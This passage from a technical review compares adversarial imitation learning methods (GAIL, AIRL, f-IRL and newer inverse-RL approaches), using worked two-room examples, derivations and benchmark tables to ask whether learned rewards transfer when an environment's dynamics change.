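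| 90/10 | 0.471 | 0.667 | −0.118 | 0.693 | 0.636 | 1.099 |

At the start, left has a higher reward than right, so the learner goes left more often. If it overshoots to 90% left, right has the higher reward and the learner moves back. At 80/20 the two rewards are equal, so the learner has no reason to change. This balancing works only because the discriminator keeps retraining. A new policy trained on the frozen rewards in the top row, without an entropy bonus, would go left every time. Ho and Ermon therefore describe the discriminator as a local cost function, useful for improving the current policy.

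The discriminator's output ends at exactly one half only if the entropy bonus is also left out. GAIL multiplies this bonus by a weight λ, and any positive weight pulls the learner towards more random choices. With λ at 0.1, the two-room learner settles on choosing left about 76% of the time, and the best discriminator gives 0.513 for left and 0.454 for right. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero for all but one of their tasks.

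None of this proves that training will continue until the distributions match. Goodfellow and colleagues prove convergence assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and that small updates can change the generated distribution directly. In practice, training takes a few steps on each network's weights instead, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs notes that the proof then doesn't apply because it relies on convexity. Training can stall or go wrong well before the distributions match.

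### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were small, classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The others used the physics simulator MuJoCo and ranged from a two-jointed reaching arm to a humanoid with 17 control inputs. Ho and Ermon trained the expert policies with TRPO on each task's true cost function, which the imitators had no access to. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. Most of the MuJoCo tasks used between 4 and 25 demonstrations, and the humanoid used between 80 and 240.

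"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" compares its method, GAIL, with behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship methods. Feature expectation matching tries to reproduce the expert's average features, and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning guards against the single feature on which the learner does worst. The table gives average scores on the walking and running tasks with the smallest set of demonstrations.

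| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIL scored at least 0.7 in almost every MuJoCo setting. The apprenticeship methods did well on Hopper but worse than random actions on Ant, as one would expect if their features suited Hopper's body but not Ant's. Cloning improved with more data. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,384 on Hopper, close to GAIL's 3,561, but on the humanoid it reached only about 60% of the expert's score even with 240 demonstrations.

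The reaching arm was the exception. With four demonstrations, cloning averaged −11 and GAIL −67, compared with −4 for the expert and −43 for random actions. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's average to −32, still well below cloning's.

These results are strong evidence that GAIL can learn a lot from a few demonstrations, though the comparison has some weaknesses. Cloning set aside 30% of its data to decide when to stop training, which is a large loss when there are only four demonstrations. On the five tasks in the table, the averages cover 50 runs of a single trained policy, so they don't show how much the results would vary with retraining. Cloning's score on Walker fell from 5,947 with 11 demonstrations to 1,599 with 25, which suggests that this variation was large. The tests also kept the dynamics the same, so they don't measure how well the policies would imitate the expert if the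 dynamics changed.

Later adversarial methods need even fewer recordings. *SD2AIL* (2025) supplements the expert's data with synthetic demonstrations. It reports best scores of 5,345 on Ant and 5,885 on HalfCheetah from one demonstration of 1,000 steps, while the demonstrator scored 4,228 and 4,663. This is impressive control, but it can't be exact imitation, which would only match the demonstrator's average score.

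### Paying in practice instead of demonstrations

GAIL needs fewer demonstrations because it practises far more in the environment. Four demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs. To learn from them, GAIL collected 50,000 pairs of its own in each of 500 rounds, or 25 million in total, on tasks such as Hopper and Ant. It collected 75 million for the humanoid. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost function. In a simulator this may only add computing time, but it could rule GAIL out on a physical robot or a public road.

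Starting adversarial imitation from a cloned policy has mostly not sped up learning as much as researchers expected. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several experimental studies in which the cloned policy deteriorated early in adversarial training, losing most of its head start. Xu, Chen and colleagues attribute this to pairing a good initial policy with a random initial reward, so that the first updates push the policy in arbitrary directions. They prove a bound on the learner's shortfall that has separate terms for the errors in the initial policy and the initial reward, and cloning reduces only the policy term.

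The proposed remedy is to get both the initial policy and the initial reward from a single round of behavioural cloning. For a soft-optimal expert, log π_E(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the true reward plus terms that cancel when comparing the returns of two policies. The logarithm of the cloned policy is therefore a sensible first reward, and in the reported experiments, adversarial training that started this way outperformed existing adversarial methods. The reward is still temporary, because adversarial training later replaces it.

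Another way to reduce practice in the real environment is to learn a model of it and train inside the model. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports needing about 60,000 real steps on Hopper and 90,000 on the humanoid, compared with 210,000 and 220,000 for a recent method without a model. These figures are hundreds of times lower than those of 2016, but the experiments used 64 demonstrations per task and the comparison is not like for like.

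Language models can practise more easily, because they can generate new answers without wear or danger. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a discriminator to separate a small model's answers from 4,000 demonstrations written by a stronger model, using a few measured properties of each answer. They then used log D as the reward. Another language model compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. Excluding ties, supervised fine-tuning (cloning) won 79.0% of comparisons, adversarial training alone won 72.1%, and fine-tuning followed by adversarial training won 85.8%. Starting from a cloned policy did help here, possibly because they fitted the discriminator before the first policy update, so the policy never learned from a random reward.

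## The case for recovering an explicit reward

Once adversarial imitation has matched the expert, its discriminator no longer ranks one behaviour above another, so it can't be used to train a new policy. If a robot then loses the use of two legs, its owner has a policy for the old body but no objective for retraining. Supporters of inverse reinforcement learning therefore think the reward is worth recovering. A reward can be compact because it describes what the expert is trying to achieve and leaves out how. People can inspect it (at least in principle), reuse it for other tasks, and run reinforcement learning on it again when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues say that recovering a reward may be preferable to direct imitation for retraining in a new environment and for inferring what an agent intends.

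The argument for matching the expert concerns performance in the environment where the expert performed, so it doesn't rebut the case for recovering an explicit reward. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that Ho and Ermon focused on the policy and so did not analyse the reward that their method also learns.

### Classical methods

Researchers in control theory had long studied how to infer an objective from behaviour. According to *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016), a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell popularised the idea in reinforcement learning. One difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

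In 2004 Abbeel and Ng used inferred rewards to learn policies, in an early form of apprenticeship learning. Gleave and Toyer explain that if the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, a learner that matches the expert's expected discounted feature totals earns the same return as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Matching these totals is therefore enough for learning a policy, but it does not determine the weights.

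In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the policy with the highest entropy among all those that reproduce the expert's feature totals. Ziebart refined the method in 2010. Finding this policy also produces a weight for each feature, and the policy is soft-optimal for the reward with those weights. The algorithm is a version of the guess-and-adjust loop described earlier. In each round, it raises the weights of features the expert collects more of than the learner does, and lowers the weights of those the expert collects less of.

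In the two-room example, let the only feature be 1 in room X and 0 in room Y. The expert reaches X 80% of the time. With a weight of zero, the learner reaches X half the time, which leaves a gap of 0.3. If the algorithm adds the whole gap to the weight, the learner reaches X 57% of the time in the next round, and the gap shrinks to 0.23. The updates stop when the weight reaches log 4 (1.386), because the learner then reaches X exactly as often as the expert. Gleave and Toyer show that the same procedure maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Treating the problem as maximum likelihood lets researchers replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network.

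Finding the soft-optimal policy in every round takes the most computation. In a deterministic environment, the model assigns a trajectory τ the probability exp(r(τ))/Z, where r(τ) is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)) over every possible trajectory. Finn and colleagues note that the first applications computed Z exactly, which is practical only in small, discrete environments with known dynamics.

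Guided cost learning, a method from 2016, estimates Z from samples instead. It samples trajectories from a policy, divides exp(r(τ)) for each by q(τ), the policy's probability of producing that trajectory, and averages the results. If X has reward 1.386 and Y has reward 0, the exponentials are 4 and 1, so Z is 5. A policy that goes left half the time gives estimates of 4/0.5 = 8 and 1/0.5 = 2, which average to 5, though each is far off. A policy that goes left 80% of the time gives 4/0.8 = 5 and 1/0.2 = 5, so every sample gives Z exactly.

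The best policy for estimating Z is therefore the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Guided cost learning moves its policy towards this one with some reinforcement learning after each change to the reward, so it finishes with both a reward and a policy. It also mixes the demonstrations into the samples, since an untrained policy may never produce the trajectories that contribute most to Z. Gleave and Toyer add that the method relied on several other tricks, including a network design suited to tasks where the agent must reach a goal.

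The restriction to deterministic environments matters because the trajectory formula treats chance outcomes as if the agent could choose them. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent that can reach a state worth 1 by a safe route in two steps, or take a risky route that reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. If the model discounts later rewards heavily enough, it predicts that the agent will take the risky route, although the safe route always has the higher expected return.

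### Building the policy into the discriminator

Finn and colleagues proved that guided cost learning is equivalent to a generative adversarial network with a special discriminator. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the expert's share of the samples as a single quantity, which depends on both the expert and the learner. But the learner's own probabilities are already available, because the policy network computes them. The discriminator can take these as given and learn only the expert's part. For a single state and action, the formula is

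D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

The only learned quantity here is f. The logit equals f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so adding log π(a|s) to it recovers f. The table shows the recovered values for the two-room example, using the best discriminator for each of three learners.

| Learner's left/right split | Logit for left | log π for left | f for left | Logit for right | log π for right | f for right |
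|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.470 | −0.693 | −0.223 | −0.916 | −0.693 | −1.609 |
| 80/20 | 0 | −0.223 | −0.223 | 0 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| 90/10 | −0.118 | −0.105 | −0.223 | 0.693 | −2.303 | −1.609 |

The logits change with the learner and become zero when it matches the expert, but f is the same in every row. D can therefore end at one half everywhere while f is still higher for left than for right. Finn and colleagues suggest that training may also be more stable because f doesn't depend on the learner. In longer tasks, f is fully independent of the learner only if the discriminator classifies whole trajectories, as theirs does. A discriminator that classifies single steps is also affected by differences in how often the expert and the learner visit each state, and these differences disappear only when the learner matches the expert.

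The policy's reward in this scheme is the logit, f − log π. The average of −log π over the policy's actions is its entropy, so training the policy is ordinary soft reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

Since the policy's probabilities are available, one could fit them directly to the recordings, which is cloning. Finn and colleagues argue that learning a reward first can still help when the policy network is too simple for the task. Suppose expert drivers pass an obstacle on either side, and the network can represent only one broad range of steering angles. Maximum likelihood makes that range cover both sides and therefore the middle, where the obstacle is. A policy trained on a learned reward tends to settle on one side, because driving down the middle scores badly. The reward function has to be flexible enough to represent both options, but Finn and colleagues think this is usually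 easier to achieve, since a reward only has to score behaviour, not generate it.

"A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models" contains no experiments. Fu and colleagues later implemented its method under the name GAN-GCL and found that it learned poorly, because a discriminator that classifies whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy little useful signal. The discriminator in their own method, AIRL, classifies single steps instead.

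### The first AIRL reward is a clone

When the policy π matches the expert policy π_E, the discriminator D equals one half. This is possible only if exp(f) equals π_E, so f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s). For a soft-optimal expert with temperature 1, this is the advantage function, Q(s,a) − V(s), which Xu and colleagues used as a starting reward.

By itself, the advantage function f in the example explains no more than a behavioural clone of the same expert does. Its two values, −0.223 and −1.609, are the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2. The clone stores exactly these numbers and learns them without any practice in the environment. If a builder swaps the corridors and we train a soft-optimal agent on this f, the agent goes left 80% of the time and mostly ends up in room Y. Fu and colleagues recognise this problem and call the advantage a heavily entangled reward, because it scores each action by what the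 optimal policy did in the training environment.

The formula also fails if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, because every other action then has zero probability, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, a page in the documentation for the `imitation` software library, therefore lists a stochastic expert policy as a requirement.

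### Separating the reward from the route

The entanglement comes from reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the state. Over a whole run, what one step adds for arriving in a state cancels what the next step subtracts for leaving it. Only −Φ at the starting state remains, and no action can change it, so the optimal policy stays the same. An advantage function is the true reward shaped this way, with V as Φ.

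Shaping is harmless as long as the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches. If the same bonus is attached to the action instead, it is correct only while that action leads to the same state. Fu and colleagues give a three-state example, which is the two-room problem with a corridor back to the start. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The reward is +1 for returning to S from A and −1 for returning from B. A different reward could give +1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b and nothing for the return trips. Both rewards make the agent choose a. If the two actions now swap destinations, an agent with the original reward switches to b, while an agent with the alternative keeps choosing a and gets −1 under the original reward on every round trip.

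Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question. When the true reward depends only on the state, they prove that a reward disentangled from all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state. AIRL therefore splits f into two learned parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

After training, the user keeps the function g as the reward and discards h. Because g receives only the state, it can't give a bonus for a particular action. The function h represents the shaping that f needs to equal the advantage.

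If training reaches the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function V plus a constant. The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the dynamics are deterministic and that the environment is decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and an environment is decomposable if a chain of links connects every pair of states. Gleave and Toyer give an example of an environment that is not decomposable, in which an agent on a chequered grid has to move to a neighbouring square at every step. Each move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no chain connects white squares to black ones. Raising the reward of every white square and lowering that of every black square by a suitable amount would therefore not change the agent's behaviour. Letting the agent stay where it is removes the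 problem. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments are decomposable, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks are.

In the two-room example, we can work out g by hand. Let γ be 1, and give each room a final step in which the agent can only stop. An action with no alternative has probability 1, so f is zero there, which makes g equal to h in each room if h is zero once the episode is over. Back at the start, the difference between f for left and f for right is −0.223 + 1.609 = 1.386, and the formula says that this is h(X) − h(Y). So g puts room X 1.386 above room Y. (Nothing leads back to the start, so the example isn't decomposable and the reward of the starting state remains undetermined. Every run passes through that state exactly once, so its reward makes no difference.)

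This reward, unlike a clone, predicts how the expert will behave if the builder swaps the corridors. The right corridor would then lead to the better room, so a soft-optimal expert would take it 80% of the time and a strictly optimal one would always take it. Swapping the corridors and watching the expert could therefore show that the reward is wrong.

The prediction would be wrong if the expert simply liked turning left, a possibility that AIRL ruled out in advance by not giving g the action as an input. The prediction therefore depends on an assumption about what kind of thing the expert cares about, as well as on the data. That assumption is sensible when the task is to reach a place, but less so when the expert also minds effort, which depends on the action.

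### Moving walls and missing legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the reward could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped reward instead.

They then ran two transfer tests in simulation. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a small maze. The way around a wall was on the left during training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and they then shrank and disabled its two front legs. For each learned reward, they trained a new policy in the changed environment. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

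| What they carried over | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL policy, with no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward on states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward was almost as good as the true one. With that reward, the damaged ant learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% of what it did with the true reward. None of the other methods got the ant to move forwards.

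The comparison with GAIL is less informative than it looks from the scores. Fu and colleagues transferred GAIL's policy to the new environment unchanged and did not retrain a policy on its discriminator, whereas they trained the AIRL policies with the new walls and the new body. A policy that was never trained on a two-legged ant is likely to fail whichever method produced it. The better comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, since new policies were trained for both after the change. Only the version with a state-only reward succeeded, which is good evidence that restricting the reward to states matters. The results don't show how GAIL would have done if it had resumed adversarial training in the new environment with the old demonstrations.

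Without a change of environment, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. Each method received 50 demonstrations per task.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL on states and actions | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL on states only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
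| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

Fu and colleagues take this as evidence against Ho and Ermon's view that learning a reward is an inefficient detour. The evidence holds for the unrestricted reward, but that reward is entangled with the dynamics. The state-only version, which transfers, did worse than GAIL on the ant and scored about half as much as GAIL on HalfCheetah. A user who wants a reward that still works when the dynamics change may have to accept worse imitation in the original environment.

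A follow-up by Qureshi and colleagues, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presents a method that learns a measure of empowerment alongside the reward and the policy. Empowerment is roughly how much an agent's actions influence its future. The method did significantly better than earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms in transfer tests that changed the environment's dynamics or structure.

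### Rewards that can train a new policy from scratch

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) raise an objection to adversarial rewards that applies even if the environment never changes. The discriminator guides the policy only through constant retraining, so its final version can't train a new policy from scratch and users discard it. Ni and colleagues want a stationary reward, a single fixed reward from which a new policy learns to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

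Their method keeps the reward in a network of its own, r_θ(s), where θ stands for the network's weights. It measures the mismatch between how often the expert visits each state, ρ_E(s), and how often a soft-optimal agent with the current reward does, ρ_θ(s). The designer can choose among several measures of mismatch, known as f-divergences, which include the Jensen-Shannon divergence used by GAIL. Ni and colleagues prove that, up to a positive constant, the gradient of the mismatch with respect to the weights is

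Cov( Σₜ h(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) )

The covariance is over the agent's own runs. The function h depends on the chosen divergence and is unrelated to AIRL's h. Because h is decreasing, gradient descent raises the reward of runs through states that the expert visits more often than the agent does.

In the two-room example, a learner that goes left half the time visits X less often than the expert and Y more often. The expert-to-learner ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for X and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for Y, so the update raises the reward of X and lowers that of Y. Once the learner reaches 80/20, both ratios are 1. Because the ratios no longer vary from run to run, the covariance is zero and the reward stops changing, with X 1.386 above Y if the temperature is 1. When only recordings are available, the method uses a discriminator to estimate the ratios as D/(1 − D). This discriminator also ends at one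 half, but this does not damage the reward, which is in a different network.

The full algorithm alternates between soft reinforcement learning on the current reward and one gradient step on the reward. When the agent is still far from the expert, the gradient contains little information, so Ni and colleagues mix expert trajectories into the calculation. This biases the gradient until the agent matches the expert. The method can also work without demonstrations, from a description of how often the agent should visit each state, such as a cluster of visits around a goal.

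To test whether the rewards were stationary, Ni and colleagues learned each one from a single demonstration and then trained a policy on it from scratch. The table shows that policy's true return as a fraction of the expert's. "MaxEnt IRL" is their neural-network implementation of Ziebart's objective.

| Source of the reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
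| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| AIRL | – | – | −0.03 | – |

The Hopper result may be weaker evidence than it appears. Gleave and Toyer note that a constant positive reward for every step before the robot falls over is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping, so a reward can produce good results in Hopper while containing almost no information about the expert. The HalfCheetah result is better evidence because episodes in that task don't end when the robot falls. The results also support the older MaxEnt objective about as much as they support f-IRL.

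Ni and colleagues ran this test on AIRL's reward only for HalfCheetah, because AIRL had already failed to imitate the expert on the other tasks. With one demonstration, AIRL's own policy reached 19% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and at most 1% elsewhere, and more demonstrations didn't help. Ni and colleagues report extensive tuning and cite two other papers with similar findings. These results are hard to reconcile with the near-expert scores of Fu and colleagues, but the experiments differed in several ways. Ni and colleagues restricted AIRL to states, which had already roughly halved its score on HalfCheetah in the original paper. They also used 1 to 16 demonstrations instead of 50, and replaced the reinforcement learning algorithm TRPO with soft actor-critic. The failure shows that AIRL is sensitive to its implementation, which is a serious practical drawback even if its theory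 is sound.

On the disabled ant, the f-IRL reward led to a score of 141.1 and the MaxEnt reward to 145.5, slightly above AIRL's 130.3. All three are less than half the 315.5 achieved with the true reward. One possible reason is that a healthy ant rarely gets into the positions a two-legged one has to crawl through, so the demonstrations provide little information about how good those positions are.

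Ni and colleagues also tested whether a learned reward could be reused in a different task. They first used f-IRL to learn a reward that would make a point visit every part of a square room equally often. This reward increased with distance from the starting corner, which makes sense because distant places are harder to reach. They then used it as the shaping function Φ in a new task, where the point had to find a distant goal despite distracting rewards along the way. Reinforcement learning on the task's own reward did badly, and adding the learned reward helped. The reward derived from GAIL's discriminator had a different pattern, which would not have produced even coverage of the room.

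### From a clone to a reward

Several newer methods avoid the adversarial game. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some of them. Maximum-likelihood IRL updates the reward and the policy in a single loop, IQ-Learn learns a Q function that implies a reward, and PIRO stabilises training by limiting changes to the reward. Successor-feature matching (2025) returns to the feature totals of apprenticeship learning and searches directly for a policy that reproduces them. Avoiding a discriminator doesn't guarantee a reusable reward, since a method that searches directly for a policy may never need to specify a reward.

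Chen and colleagues propose a method that starts with a behavioural clone and works without alternating between reward and policy updates. The clone is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise step by step from a random sample. To do this, the network has to learn which small changes to an action would make it more like the expert's, expressed mathematically as the gradient of log π_E(a|s) with respect to the action. For a soft-optimal expert, log π_E is (Q − V)/T, and V doesn't depend on the action. We can therefore use the clone to find how Q changes from one action to another within each state.

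A clone doesn't show how Q compares between states. Adding any function b(s) to both Q and V leaves the clone's behaviour unchanged, but changes the implied reward, Q(s,a) − γV(s′), by b(s) − γb(s′). This is reward shaping again, with −b as Φ. The same information was missing in the first version of AIRL, where f was the logarithm of a clone. AIRL supplies it by making the reward depend only on the state. Chen and colleagues instead choose the b that keeps the implied rewards small across recorded transitions, and they fix the value of states where the task has ended at zero. Performance fell on every task when they left out b, which confirms that the choice of b matters, though the demonstrations alone don't determine it.

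Tests of the method covered three mazes and three robot manipulation tasks, and measured the correlation between each learned reward and the true one on the same states and actions. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Method | Average correlation with the true reward | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Loop-free IRL | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 |
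| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 |

AIRL performed reasonably well here, which suggests that the set-up contributed a lot to its collapse in Ni and colleagues' experiments. The loop-free method was also faster. On the smallest maze it took 0.43 hours, including training the clone, while AIRL took 1.38. But it needs enough demonstrations to cover the relevant actions, and its performance fell when Chen and colleagues gave it half or a quarter of the data.

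For the mazes and a simulated kitchen, they also trained new policies on the learned rewards, and the loop-free method was at or near the top in most cases. These policies ran in the same environments as the demonstrations, with no walls moved. The experiments therefore test whether a reward can train a new policy from scratch, but not whether the rule for choosing b would send the two-room agent to the right after the corridors change.

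## Whether a discriminator that ends at one half has failed

Fu and colleagues call GAIL's discriminator "unsuitable as a reward" because at the optimum it outputs 0.5 for every state and action. Ho and Ermon treat the same outcome as the goal, since the learner has matched the expert when the discriminator can't distinguish between them.

Both positions are reasonable, because an output of one half can support the claims that the policy is good, that the final discriminator is useless as a reward, and that GAIL as a whole does not explain the expert. The output alone does not establish any of these. The first claim matters to somebody who wants a policy, and the second to somebody who wants to retrain a damaged robot.

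### One half without a match

If the learner's occupancy equals the expert's, the best possible discriminator outputs one half. But we can infer from an output of one half that the occupancies match only if the discriminator is close to the best possible one.

Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, describe a case where a discriminator near chance probably didn't mean that the learner had matched the expert. They trained GAIL on a simulation of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68, just below the chance level of 0.693, and its accuracy was between 55% and 60%. But the learner played badly. It hovered passively near the centre and scored 0.116 goals per episode, compared with 0.102 for a behavioural clone. It also lost its own peg in a goal more often than the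 clone.

They then took recorded expert states and varied only the distance between peg and ball. The logit fell steadily from 0.09 to 0 as the distance grew, so the discriminator had correctly learned to associate a short distance with the expert. But D fell only from 0.52 to 0.50, and the policy didn't exploit this difference.

The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the learner could command 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator may therefore have separated the two by speed and made little use of position, though Sohm and colleagues don't claim that the expert's narrow range caused the bad play. A rule based only on speed would have classified nearly every sample from the learner's final policy correctly, so a loss of 0.68 looks far from optimal. One possible reason for the high loss is that the researchers froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy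 on the learner's samples passed 75%.

A more direct check is to stop updating the policy and train the discriminator again. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports this experiment on a walking task with 74 motion clips. After adversarial training, the retrained discriminator's loss fell rapidly, which indicates that it could separate the learner from the expert almost perfectly. An output near one half is therefore much better evidence that the learner matches the expert if a retrained discriminator also outputs about one half.

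### A measure of what is left to learn

Even when the match is real, the final discriminator makes a poor reward, because its logit compares the expert with the current learner. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, derive this from ordinary classification. If a fraction z of the training samples come from the expert, the best classifier's logit is

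log(z/(1 − z)) + log(ρ_E/ρ_π)

with both occupancies normalised. The first term is zero when the expert and the learner have equal weight, as they do in GAIL. (A programmer who pooled 200 expert pairs with 50,000 learner pairs, without reweighting them, would see D settle at 0.004 after a perfect match.) The second term is the log of the density ratio, and it is zero wherever the two visit equally often.

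Arenz and Neumann point out that nobody can recover the two densities from their ratio. The logit is 0.47 when the expert takes an action 80% of the time and the learner 50%, but also when the expert takes it 16% of the time and the learner 10%. It shows that the learner should take the action more often, but not whether the expert takes it often.

Adversarial methods differ in how they turn this ratio into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists four common choices, all functions of the logit x alone.

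| Method | Reward | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) = log(1 + eˣ) | 0.313 | 0.693 | 1.313 |
| GAIL-heuristic | log D = −log(1 + e⁻ˣ) | −1.313 | −0.693 | −0.313 |
| AIRL | x | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| FAIRL | −x eˣ | 0.368 | 0 | −2.718 |

FAIRL seems backwards because it rewards the learner for visiting a state-action pair somewhat more often than the expert does. Chirra and colleagues cite an argument that this makes the learner cover the expert's behaviour from the outside in. Whatever the reward formula, a logit of zero everywhere gives every pair the same reward, so changing the formula can't restore a ranking that the logit no longer contains.

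Saving a discriminator from earlier in training doesn't solve the problem, because its reward is specific to the learner as it was then. If the two-room learner goes left 90% of the time, fully maximising the frozen reward makes it go right every time, and its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the expert rises from 0.04 to 1.61. Arenz and Neumann give this as a general reason why adversarial imitation needs small policy updates, and why its reward doesn't solve the inverse reinforcement learning problem.

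Their remedy is to add the log-probability of the policy that the discriminator was trained against, which we can call π_old:

r(s,a) = log(ρ_E/ρ_old) + log π_old(a|s)

The new policy maximises this reward plus its own entropy. Arenz and Neumann prove that, with an optimal discriminator, any policy that does better than π_old on this objective is also closer to the expert, however large the update. In the two-room example, the reward is −0.223 for left and −1.609 for right, whichever learner we start from. AIRL recovers the same values for f, and they argue that AIRL is an instance of their non-adversarial method.

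### What an entropy bonus leaves behind

GAIL's final discriminator isn't completely flat if the learner also gets a bonus for randomness. Take a single decision and hold the discriminator fixed. The learner chooses its probabilities to maximise

Σ π(a) × [−log(1 − D(a))] − λ Σ π(a) log π(a)

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. The second sum, with its minus sign, is λ times the entropy. We handle the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier μ, and set the slope with respect to each π(a) to zero:

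−log(1 − D(a)) − λ log π(a) − λ − μ = 0

Since λ and μ are the same for every action, this gives

−log(1 − D(a)) = λ log π(a) + constant

When the learner matches the expert exactly, the left side is log 2 for every action. The right side is then the same for every action only if λ is zero or the expert chooses evenly among the actions. For any other expert, the learner settles slightly closer to an even split than the expert does, and the discriminator's output still differs slightly between actions, which offsets the effect of the bonus. The table shows where the two-room learner ends up, assuming the best discriminator.

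| λ | Learner goes left | D for left | D for right | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75.9% | 0.513 | 0.454 | 0.115 |
| 0.01 | 79.6% | 0.5014 | 0.4946 | 0.0136 |
| 0.001 | 79.96% | 0.5001 | 0.4994 | 0.0014 |
| 0 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In principle, the reward in any row with a positive λ can train a new policy. Dividing the difference by λ gives the log of the learner's odds, so a new learner with the same entropy bonus would reproduce the split.

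In practice, a small λ makes this very fragile. With λ at 0.001, an error of 0.001 in D for one action changes that action's reward by about 0.002, which is more than the whole difference in reward between the two actions. The fresh learner's odds of going left would change from 4 to 1 to either 30 to 1 or about 1 to 2, depending on the direction of the error. Sampling alone makes such errors likely. In 200 recorded choices, the share of lefts has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, while the learner's share differs from the expert's by only 0.04 points.

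The surviving information in this example also isn't new, because it is the log of the learner's policy multiplied by λ, and the policy network already stores those probabilities without the noise. In longer tasks the same condition applies to the value of an action, Q, so the discriminator's reward could also contain information about which states lead to better ones. That reward would still be fitted to the training environment, with nothing to separate it from the dynamics.

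The exception doesn't arise in most of the original experiments, because Ho and Ermon used an entropy bonus only on the reaching arm. They tried weights λ of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 on that task. With four demonstrations, raising λ from 0 to 0.001 improved the score, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level over repeated training runs. With 11 demonstrations, the average score was highest without the bonus.

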